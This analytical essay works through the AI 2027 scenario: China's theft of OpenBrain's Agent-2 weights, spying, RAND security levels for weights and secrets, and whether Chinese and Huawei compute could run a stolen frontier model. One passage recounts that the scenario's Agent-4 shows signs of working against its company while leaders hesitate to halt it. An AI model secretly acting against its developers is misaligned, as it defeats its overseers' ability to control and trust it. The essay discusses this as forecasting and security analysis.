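DeepCent's lag grows from two months in August to three in November, so in those three months it makes the progress that OpenBrain made in two. This is slower than in the spring and summer. One possible reason is that compute matters more as AI researchers become plentiful, and AI 2027 describes OpenBrain as badly short of compute for experiments in September. Sabotage could also explain it. With an elasticity of 0.4, sabotage would need to slow DeepCent by only 12 percent, and Dean puts the slowdown at 10 percent in August, rising to 40 percent in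 December.

The December multipliers don't fit this account. OpenBrain's is 1,000 and DeepCent's is 200, a level OpenBrain passed only about a month and a half earlier. If DeepCent were still three months behind, its multiplier would be around 50, as OpenBrain's was in September. So DeepCent is catching up at the end of the year in the data table, despite the sabotage, but falling behind in the story.

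### What the weights gave DeepCent and what the spies added

DeepCent's own models gave it a multiplier of 1.5 in December 2026, and Agent-2 gave OpenBrain one of 3. Stealing Agent-2 therefore roughly doubled the help that DeepCent got from AI. DeepCent's multiplier then more than tripled, from 3 to 10, between February and August. The stolen weights alone could not have caused this increase, because they contained neither of the methods behind Agent-3.

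In AI 2027, DeepCent improves on Agent-2 by using it for DeepCent's own research and then training it further, and by spying on OpenBrain's later work. By August, DeepCent has done this further training and learned from a spy about Agent-3's abilities and design and the plans for Agent-4.

Dean assumes that China has many informants before the theft and loses nearly all of them afterwards. In December 2026, 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to the most important secrets are passing them to China. By April 2027, OpenBrain has cut access to 300 people, three of whom are informants, and the last one is caught in August. DeepCent therefore has between one and three people inside OpenBrain for most of the time that it goes from 3x to 10x.

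DeepCent's own research could have taken it most of the way. Suppose Agent-2 never gets better at research and gives DeepCent a constant research multiplier of 3, which falls to 2.3 because DeepCent has half the compute. DeepCent would still make nearly 14 months of progress in the six months after the theft. OpenBrain had made that much by about 10 May, when its multiplier was around 7. The spies and any improvements to the model would only have to supply the rest, which took OpenBrain just over a month.

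If DeepCent keeps upgrading the model it uses for research, it may not need the spies. With an elasticity of 0.4, its model would reach 13x by August without stolen secrets, or 9x if it lost the first month. The scenario's figure of 10x is between these.

The spies may still have contributed a lot, because their contribution can't be separated from the elasticity. If the elasticity were 1, DeepCent's own research would leave it three to three and a half months behind in August, and the spies would have to make up one to one and a half months to reduce the lag to two. A large effect of compute combined with very useful spies fits the scenario about as well as a modest effect combined with spies who add almost nothing. The main reason to prefer the second explanation is the multiplier of 25, which depends on an elasticity well below 1.

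The calculation also assumes that equal algorithmic progress gives DeepCent an equally good model, even though DeepCent has fewer chips for training. In Dean's compute projections, Agent-3 gets another 10^28 arithmetic operations of training between March and August, on top of the 2 × 10^28 that went into Agent-2. If DeepCent had Agent-3's full design from the start and spent the same share of its compute on training, it could do half of this additional training by August. OpenBrain reached that point around the end of May.

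Even if DeepCent knew everything about Agent-3, its training would therefore be about two and a half months behind, unless it took chips away from experiments. This limit matters more from August, when DeepCent loses its last informant and has to train its own models without stolen weights or new secrets.

### A shorter lag and a larger lead

If DeepCent had not stolen Agent-2 and were still six months behind in August, it would have the multiplier that OpenBrain had in February, between 3 and 3.5. OpenBrain's American rivals in the scenario, which steal nothing, are a rough comparison. In July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are also about six months behind.

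Without the stolen model, DeepCent's lag would probably have grown beyond six months. With half the compute and an elasticity of 0.4, it would reach about seven and a half months by August, when DeepCent's model would give a 2.5x multiplier. Theft, further training and spying together therefore give DeepCent a multiplier three or four times as high as it would otherwise have had. DeepCent might have made some of that gain without the theft, since China already had informants at OpenBrain.

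OpenBrain's progress lead nevertheless grows. In mid-2026, a six-month lag at 1.5 times human-only speed is a progress lead of nine months. Just before the theft, the same lag is a progress lead of about 13 months because OpenBrain is working faster, and the theft erases at most that much. By August the lag is only two months, but OpenBrain has made about 33 months of progress in those two months. Even if the lag is 1.6 months, as half the pace implied, the progress lead is 28 months.

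By November, when Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at 250, OpenBrain's three-month lead contains about 24 years of progress at human-only speed. Diminishing returns might make that progress worth much less than the figure suggests. But a forecast that gives the lag only in months would leave out nearly all of the change since 2026.

The choice of measure affects a decision in the story. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks the company to stop using it. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate partly because DeepCent is "just two months behind". With an elasticity of 0.4, DeepCent would take 2.6 months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two, so OpenBrain could stop all research for that long before losing the lead.

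The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a safer successor, rather than stop completely. Agent-3 sped up OpenBrain's research 25x in August. DeepCent's model in September would give a speedup of about 16x, or 12x after accounting for DeepCent having half the compute. OpenBrain would therefore still do research about twice as fast as DeepCent, until DeepCent's better models let it match OpenBrain's speed in about mid-November. The switch would have a drawback, since a safer successor might also be less capable, but OpenBrain would lose its lead more slowly than the two-month lag suggests.

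DeepCent's gain from the theft also wears off. If it keeps covering three months of OpenBrain's progress every four months, its lag grows by about a week each month. A lag of one month in April 2027 would become three months by December 2027 and six by December 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives nearly the same range for the scenario. It puts China three to six months behind through 2028, despite stealing both weights and secrets, and attributes the gap to compute. That range excludes the two-month lag from August to October 2027, when DeepCent is closest after the theft.

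DeepCent's gain from the theft would have more time to erode if the intelligence explosion were slower. AI 2027 says that AI progress through 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. If the six months between the theft and August took 30 months instead, and DeepCent still had half the compute, its lag would grow to more than seven months by the time OpenBrain reached 25x. That lag would be longer than the one before the theft, but shorter than if DeepCent had stolen nothing.

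## AI 2027: when to steal, and whether a second theft is possible

In AI 2027, DeepCent's gain from theft depends on when China steals and how often. China passes up the chance to steal Agent-1 in 2026, takes Agent-2 in February 2027 and never steals another model. On the scenario's numbers, waiting was a good decision unless China thought a later attempt would probably fail. The assumption that China steals only once is harder to defend. If China could steal a new model every few months, its chip shortage would have much less effect on how far its models fell behind.

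### Agent-1 now or a better model later

In AI 2027, China's leaders think in mid-2026 that they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. Stealing Agent-1 would raise their research speed by nearly 50 percent at most. A later model would help them more, but OpenBrain might tighten its security before they could take it.

Suppose China can steal either a 1.5x model in July 2026 or a 3x model in February 2027. It needs a month to get the copy running and doesn't improve it afterwards. Suppose also that China's own models already give a multiplier of 1.2, so the early theft adds 0.3 months of human-speed progress every month and the late theft adds 1.8. By August 2027, China would have gained 3.6 months of progress from using the early copy for 12 months, or 9 months of progress from using the late copy for five.

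China should therefore wait if it thinks the later theft has more than a 40 percent chance of success. The table repeats the calculation for other values of China's own multiplier.

| China's own multiplier | Gain by August 2027 from the early theft | Gain by August 2027 from the late theft | Chance of later success needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 months | 10 months | 60% |
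| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 9 months | 40% |
| 1.4 | 1.2 months | 8 months | 15% |

The better China's own models are, the stronger its reason to wait before stealing. A chip shortage doesn't change whether it should wait, as long as the shortage reduces the gains from stealing now and stealing later by the same fraction.

The table keeps China's own multiplier fixed, which makes the early theft look better than it is. In the data behind the scenario, DeepCent reaches 1.5x without any theft in December 2026, so a 1.5x copy would be no help after that. If China's own multiplier rises steadily from 1.2 in July to 1.5 in December and 2.5 the following August, a 12 percent chance of later success is enough to justify waiting. DeepCent also has more chips later on, with 10 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 compared with about 6 percent in mid-2026, when it can use almost half of China's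 12 percent.

If China cared only about its position in April 2027, however, it should steal Agent-1 even if it were certain of getting Agent-2 later. If its own multiplier is 1.2, stealing Agent-1 early would add 2.4 months of progress by then, compared with 1.8 months from stealing Agent-2 later.

The same consideration limits how long China should wait. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, but China would have only a month to use a copy stolen then by August. That copy would add 8.8 months of progress, slightly less than the 9 months from the February theft. The February theft's advantage grows if China improves its copy, as DeepCent does in the story. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, partly because it has waited too long.

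China could also have improved a stolen Agent-1, which is the best argument for taking it early. But OpenBrain would then probably have tightened its security before it had Agent-2, so when to steal depends on whether a thief gets only one attempt. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee raises the possibility that attackers have only "one chance", but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard.

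### Security levels for weights and secrets

AI 2027 rates OpenBrain's defences on a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker a developer can reliably keep out. Dean summarises the attackers as follows.

| Security level (SL) | Attacker | Budget | Time and staff |
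|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
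| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

State agencies worldwide carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 security is meant to stop. Stealing the leading AI model would probably be a top priority for China, so OpenBrain would need SL5 to be reasonably sure of preventing it.

Dean splits each security level in two because a developer can protect its weights far better than its algorithmic secrets. The weights are a file of about 2 terabytes, while a thief of algorithmic secrets needs to take only 1 kilobyte a month. According to RAND, weights are also easier to guard because many employees need to know a model's design, but most can use the model without read access to the whole weights file. A company can therefore put the file behind an interface that resists copying.

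Dean counts a level as reached for weights when the developer has a 95 percent chance of stopping that level's attacker from taking the file within two months. This standard is demanding for one attempt, but less so for many. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 14 attempts would more likely than not succeed.

The two-month limit also means a developer can raise its security level just by making theft slower. OpenBrain relies on this after Agent-2 is stolen.

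### Why AI 2027 has only one theft

OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 almost immediately, when an AI agent monitoring its network traffic notices an unusual transfer. (In the supplement, Dean more cautiously predicts that the American government will find out within a month.) The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, with orders to make preventing another theft their top priority.

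OpenBrain's quickest fix is to close many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and a thief would need more than three months to copy it out over the remaining connections. According to AI 2027, closing the connections slows OpenBrain's research only a little and raises the security of its weights to SL4.

SL4 wouldn't guarantee safety against an operation with a billion dollars and a thousand experts, which China could mount. In the scenario, the US relies on advance warning instead. Its intelligence agencies inspect the data centres and watch for Chinese preparations, and they are confident they would know about an attempt beforehand. In August, some Chinese officials propose another theft, but the scenario never depicts one.

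A slow theft would also do DeepCent little good. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. If it needed three months to copy Agent-3 and another month to get it running, the model would be four months old by then and worse than the one DeepCent could build itself. OpenBrain therefore only has to slow a theft enough that the copy arrives too late to be useful.

Some readers of the scenario think China would probably still steal again, because it could need to take less data. Companies have been getting more of their models' ability from *post-training*, the training that follows a model's first long run on text, and this can make a smaller model as good as a larger one. Developers can also compress models. A thief that already had a similar model might need only the changes from post-training. Distillation, or training a model on another's outputs, requires no weights.

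AI 2027 itself supports parts of this objection. Agent-3 and Agent-4 share the same early training, and Agent-4 is better mainly because of more and better post-training. A thief with a copy of Agent-3 would therefore have much of what went into Agent-4, though nobody knows how much of the remaining difference the thief could make up. Dean also expects the leading models to get smaller after early 2027 as algorithms become more efficient, so OpenBrain would have to keep tightening its limits to maintain the same delay.

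If 10 terabytes take three months to remove, 3.3 terabytes take one month at the same rate. If it takes another month to get the model running, the copy will be two months old by then, about as good as what DeepCent already has in August. Dean's 2 terabytes would take about 18 days to remove and leave the copy 1.6 months old, so the second theft would reduce DeepCent's lag by less than two weeks. Even removing only one terabyte would reduce it by just three weeks.

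OpenBrain is working at 25 times human-only speed in August, so it makes about 17 months of human-speed progress in three weeks. China would have to weigh that progress against the cost of the operation and the risk of retaliation, since the Americans answered the first theft with cyberattacks. A second theft seems unattractive unless the models shrink, in which case it seems more likely than the story suggests.

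### What repeated theft would change

After a single theft, a follower with fewer chips gradually falls behind again, but repeated theft limits its lag. Suppose the follower copies the leader's current model every T months and needs d months to get each copy running. Each copy is then d months old when it comes into use and T + d months old when the next one replaces it. The follower's lag can never be longer than T + d months, however few chips it has, provided it can run the model.

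The follower's own research keeps the lag below the ceiling. Let r be the number of months of the leader's progress that the follower can make by itself in one month. Just before a new copy comes into use,

longest lag = d + (1 − r) × T

A follower that does no useful research has an r of 0 and reaches the ceiling of T + d every time. The next table uses a delay of one month to get each copy running and a compute elasticity of 0.4. Its last column gives the lag two years after a copy comes into use if there is no further theft.

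| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Theft every 3 months | Theft every 6 months | Theft every 12 months | One theft, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.7 months | 2.5 months | 3.9 months | 6.8 months |
| One tenth | 2.8 months | 4.6 months | 8.2 months | 15.4 months |
| Too little for any research | 4 months | 7 months | 13 months | 25 months |

With a theft every three months, a follower with half the leader's compute is never more than 1.7 months behind, and one with a tenth is never more than 2.8 months behind. If there is only one theft, their lags differ by more than eight months after two years. So compute largely determines the lag after a single theft, but when thefts are frequent, their timing matters more than compute does.

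If theft were frequent, the leader also could not lengthen the follower's lag by doing research faster, because the follower would receive the results with the next copy. The leader could lengthen the lag only by making theft rarer or slower, or by making the copies harder to use. If the leader slowed its research, a follower that depended on theft would have to slow down too.

The follower can't overtake the leader by copying, however, because every copy is d months old when the follower starts using it. The follower's shortage of chips also limits how much research it can do with each copy.

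AI 2027 leaves little time for repeated theft. Dean expects OpenBrain to reach SL5 for its weights in late 2027, about 12 months after SL3, with help from AI systems and the government. That would leave China at most ten months after the theft of Agent-2 for a second theft. But if AI research moved as fast as in the story while data-centre security still took several years, the leader would have to guard far more valuable models with defences at SL3 or SL4.

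### Security against states in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, Dean put AI start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in security for their weights and thought Google might be at SL3. He estimated that about 1,000 employees at such a start-up worked with the weights in their daily research, which made insiders the main obstacle to SL3. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to keep them increasingly inside data centres.

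That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement of ASL-3, a set of protections it had defined for more dangerous models. According to *ryan_greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of short posts, the requirement no longer covered theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place. The company called the narrower requirement a minor change. Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access. He also objected to lowering a standard just before claiming to meet it.

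Dean expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later blog post from that year, also puts them at roughly SL3, which is not enough to stop a state. This is an outsider's estimate, and no company publishes enough detail for anyone to check it. Anthropic's narrower requirement is another reason for caution, since the attackers at SL3 include disgruntled employees.

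SL5 is further off. Dean anonymously polled security professionals at workshops on what reaching it would take. Most thought companies would need government help, and there was some agreement that even a top-priority effort would take more than six months. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo also warns that AI will make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If so, a company that leaves its defences unchanged will gradually fall to a lower security level.

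Some of the preparation has started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of the rules that an SL5 data centre would have to follow. They aim for security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states, a modest promise for the highest level on the scale. Companies still have to build data centres that meet the standard. The task force's three-year target, counted from the talk in May 2025, ends in 2028, several months after Dean's date for OpenBrain.

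Secrets will probably take longer to protect than weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate five-level scale for algorithmic insights, similar to the one Dean created for AI 2027. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge among employees so that few people know a whole method. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings and intensive vetting, and might have to restrict travel, remote work and communication. Some of this could require government support and years of preparation. Dean doesn't expect OpenBrain to reach the top level for secrets until 2028, even with superhuman AI doing much of the surveillance. A rival that could no longer steal weights might therefore continue to steal methods.

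As of May 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading company's weights. RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, and cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both models leaked to the public, and no state is known to have stolen either.

The most serious recent incident also wasn't a theft of weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company began its limited release. The group could use the model on Anthropic's computers but didn't have a copy, so Anthropic could cut off its access, which wouldn't have been possible if the group had stolen the weights.

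In the same year, traders were betting play money on Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models ...*, a market on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose such a theft before 2027. The market was still open in May 2026, with the probability at 41 percent. One automated trader that had checked the exact conditions estimated 18 percent instead. Neither number is good evidence of how often thefts happen, because a theft counts only if a company discovers and announces it.

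A developer might discover the theft if the thief released the model or sold access to it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on a suspected copy. The developer couldn't run that test if a state used the copy only for its own research.

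## Running a stolen frontier model on Chinese chips

In AI 2027, the need for chips to run the stolen model is a fairly loose limit on the thief. OpenBrain uses only about 6 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers, so a follower with half as much compute could run just as many with 12 percent of its own, or 24 percent if it had no chips designed for running models. A follower with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute would have to give up most of its other work to run that many. China's position in late 2026 falls between the two, and much of the compute Chinese companies use is in foreign data centres.

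### Memory, speed and the number of copies

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, along with the *working memory* of each running copy, a record of the text it has processed and written so far. Chips can often do the arithmetic faster than they can read the data, so *memory bandwidth*, the amount of data a chip can read per second, tends to limit how fast the copies generate text. Memory size limits how many copies fit. Operations per second, which H100-equivalents measure, matter more for training.

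The chips can read the weights once for many copies of the model, but they have to read each copy's working memory separately. Running more copies at once therefore produces more text in total but slows each copy. MLCommons, an industry group that tests AI hardware, measured this in November 2026 on a system built from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced about 49,000 tokens a second when it handled 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per request. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per request.

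In *Compute Forecast*, Dean works through the same trade-off for a chip he expects the leading company to design for itself by 2027. The chip has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200 and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at four bits each, takes up 5 terabytes. The rest of one chip's memory has room for the working memory of about 440 copies, at 25 gigabytes each, and each copy writes 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share the model and serve only ten copies, each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second. With 1,000 chips, the company could run 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones, and the slow ones would write about 15 times as many tokens in total.

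For early 2027, Dean gives OpenBrain's researchers 4,000 of these chips, which equal 400,000 H100s in computing power and 800,000 in bandwidth. As a compromise, he chooses to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each, which he counts as about 20 times human thinking speed. His example produces exactly these figures if the chips work in groups of four and each group serves 300 copies. To generate one token for every copy, a group reads 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of working memory, and its bandwidth allows this 230 times a second. Each copy uses the bandwidth of 2.7 H100s.

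The chips' processing speed limits the number of copies more than Dean's focus on bandwidth suggests. A model normally does about two operations per parameter for each token, so running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second would need 87 percent of the chips' theoretical peak at four-bit precision. Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean assumes that chips achieve 30 to 40 percent of their peak. At 40 percent, OpenBrain could run only about 140,000 copies at that speed, unless its model did fewer operations per token than a standard model of the same size.

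### The cost of matching the leader's copies

A follower with half of OpenBrain's compute, the same kinds of chips and the same 6 percent share could run 150,000 copies. With ordinary chips it could run about 75,000, because they have roughly one H100's bandwidth for each H100-equivalent of arithmetic, half as much as OpenBrain's special chips. The table extends the calculation to followers with less compute, keeping the speed at 230 tokens a second.

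| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Copies on 6% of its compute, with special chips | Copies on 6%, with ordinary chips | Share needed for 300,000 copies, with special chips | Share needed, with ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 150,000 | 75,000 | 12% | 24% |
| One quarter | 75,000 | 37,500 | 24% | 48% |
| One tenth | 30,000 | 15,000 | 60% | More than it has |

The ordinary-chip columns probably underestimate the follower. If arithmetic limits OpenBrain to 140,000 copies, its extra bandwidth is mostly wasted. A follower with half the compute and ordinary chips could then run about 70,000 copies on 6 percent of its compute, which is half of OpenBrain's number instead of a quarter. It could match OpenBrain by using a little over 12 percent.

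The follower could also run the same number of copies at a lower speed. With half the compute and ordinary chips, 6 percent of that compute would be enough to run 300,000 copies at about 58 tokens a second. By Dean's measure, each copy would still run at about five times the speed of human thought.

If the follower wants both the number and the speed, it has to take the extra chips from other uses. Dean expects OpenBrain to spend 14 percent of its compute on experiments in early 2027, rising to 35 percent by the end of the year. The next table shows what a follower would have left for experiments if it divided its compute the same way and took all the extra chips for its AI researchers from its experiment budget.

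| Quarter of 2027 | Experiments, with 6% for researchers | With 12% for researchers | With 24% for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 8% | Nothing, and 4 points short |
| Second | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| Third | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| Fourth | 35% | 29% | 17% |

With a compute elasticity of 0.4, cutting experiments from 14 to 8 percent of compute would slow research by about 20 percent. Doubling the copies would have to make research 25 percent faster to compensate, which is doubtful because each additional copy adds less than the one before. By the fourth quarter, the same 6-point cut would slow research by only 7 percent, but a cut large enough to give the copies 24 percent of compute would slow it by 25 percent.

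The compute for extra researchers doesn't all have to come from experiments, however. In early 2027, OpenBrain uses another 20 percent of its compute to serve customers. A state-backed project could leave most customers to other companies and use that compute to run four times as many researchers without cutting its experiments. Real companies may be able to shift an even larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its models.

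So inference is not a hard limit for a follower with half the leader's compute, and the follower may not even want to run as many copies as the leader. Dean keeps the share of OpenBrain's compute that runs copies at 6 percent all year because he expects research labour to be abundant and chips for experiments to be scarce. A follower with the same model would also have to divide its chips between copies and experiments, with fewer for both.

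### Huawei's clusters

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 chips in one rack. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a network with 6,912 optical modules that lets every chip communicate directly with every other. Fast connections help with inference because they let many chips divide the work of reading a large model's weights.

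Huawei's CloudMatrix has about 49 terabytes of memory and can read about 1,230 terabytes a second, based on chip specifications in a 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei's plans. By Dean's figures, 72 Nvidia B200s have about 14 terabytes and read 576 terabytes a second. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would fit in either system's memory. Huawei's system does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips, and each chip exchanges data with the others at less than half the speed.

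Some readers of AI 2027 thought the scenario underrated hardware like CloudMatrix, a large group of tightly connected chips that Huawei presented at about the time the scenario came out. They argued that fast inference with big reasoning models requires such a cluster, and that China had previously lacked one. *Compute Forecast* says little about how China makes chips, but defenders replied that it already included Chinese production, smuggling and legal purchases. They estimated that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as American systems, and said American companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones.

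Later evidence mostly supports the forecast. CloudMatrix showed that Huawei could design a competitive system, but not that China could make the parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea. Dean expected Chinese chips to be around three years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI now expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The critics were right that Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running models. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much four-bit arithmetic as the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip for generating text, but has only twice the memory bandwidth. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

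Software could be a bigger obstacle for a thief than the hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not finish a training run, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but Epoch AI notes that even on identical chips, the choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold. A thief would also have to adapt a model designed for other hardware.

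*MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes a recent result that looks much better for Huawei. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300. MiniMax achieved this partly by moving the model's working memory onto solid-state drives. The comparison is between different models, though, so it reflects MiniMax's design as well as Huawei's chip. At that speed, a 950DT can read at most 2.5 gigabytes from its main memory for each token. Dean's model needs to read about 42 gigabytes per token even when 300 copies share the weights, so the same chip would run it at fewer than 100 tokens a second.

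### China's compute in late 2026

Huawei's larger problem is how few chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would have less than 4 percent of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's. Half of Huawei's chips use slower memory because it cannot get enough of the fast kind. Even so, the mix that Epoch AI estimates would have about 5 percent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output. If all of these Huawei chips ran Dean's model, they would have enough bandwidth for about 400,000 copies. Matching OpenBrain's 300,000 copies would take three quarters of Huawei's production for the year.

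Fast memory will stay scarce for some time. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei could ship chips with as much total memory bandwidth as 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. That would raise the bandwidth it ships from 1.4 to 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

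The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia shows how this scarcity affects a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could draw, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips were in operation, equivalent in compute to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the largest data centre in August 2024 had about as much compute as Horinger.

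If the whole site ran Dean's model, the site's memory bandwidth would support about 35,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The 910C's slow arithmetic would cut that to about 14,000 if the chips reached 40 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. The copies don't all have to run in one place, so China could add more at other sites. A small site is more of a disadvantage for large training runs, which need many chips working closely together.

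Horinger also suggests a larger cost penalty than the AI 2027 defenders thought. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts and its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Dean's figures for Nvidia's B200 imply about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and he forecast an average cost of $20,000 to $25,000 in 2025 and 2026. China has plenty of electricity, so the higher power use probably matters less than the price and supply of chips.

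Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips are useful for ordinary research but risky for running stolen weights, because the data centre's operator might discover the model, and the operator's government could order it to cut off the customer.

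Legal purchases of Nvidia chips could quickly increase China's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would be even more useful for running a stolen model than their calculation speed suggests, since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has a third more memory bandwidth. Exports on that scale face obstacles on both sides. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

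Dean forecast that China would keep about 12 or 13 percent of the world's AI compute through 2027. Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and rented chips bring China's total to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies worldwide had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone adds 23 million in 2026. China's 2.5 million is less than 6 percent of the world total. That figure leaves out smuggled Nvidia chips, those that China bought legally, older Huawei chips and the output of other Chinese companies. These would have to add at least 2.7 million H100-equivalents for the forecast to be right.

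For a race between two companies, the leader's own compute matters more than the world total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had quadrupled its compute in each of the previous two years. Quadrupling again in 2026 would give it about 7 million, the figure Dean forecast for OpenBrain in early 2027. A Chinese project that pooled all 2.5 million H100-equivalents would have a little over a third as much, or about a fifth with Huawei's chips alone.

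Running 300,000 copies of Dean's model would then take roughly 30 percent of the larger pool's bandwidth, or nearly half of Huawei's. Both figures assume that Huawei's software works as well as Nvidia's and that Beijing can take chips away from everyone else using them. Taking those chips would deprive other users when supply is already short. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

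Comparisons in H100-equivalents may also miss how quickly newer chips are improving at inference. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used this index to find that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A leader that keeps buying the newest chips could therefore gain more inference capacity than its H100-equivalents suggest, while a rival that depends on older ones would miss much of that gain.

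### Models that need a lot of inference

Some models get much of their ability from long reasoning or from making many attempts at a problem. Their weights could be less valuable to steal, because the thief has to run all that computation on its own chips every time it uses the model. If each research task needs ten times as many tokens, the thief's chips will complete a tenth as many tasks.

The leader has to generate those tokens too, so heavier inference doesn't by itself change how many copies the thief has relative to the leader. But it makes it harder for the thief to catch up by using a larger share of its compute. If the leader used 30 percent of its compute to run AI researchers instead of 6 percent, a thief with half as much compute and similar chips would need to use 60 percent to match it. If the leader used more than 50 percent, the thief could not match it even with all its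 compute. In AI 2027, the thief has room to compensate for the inference limit this way largely because Dean expects 6 percent to be enough for the leader.

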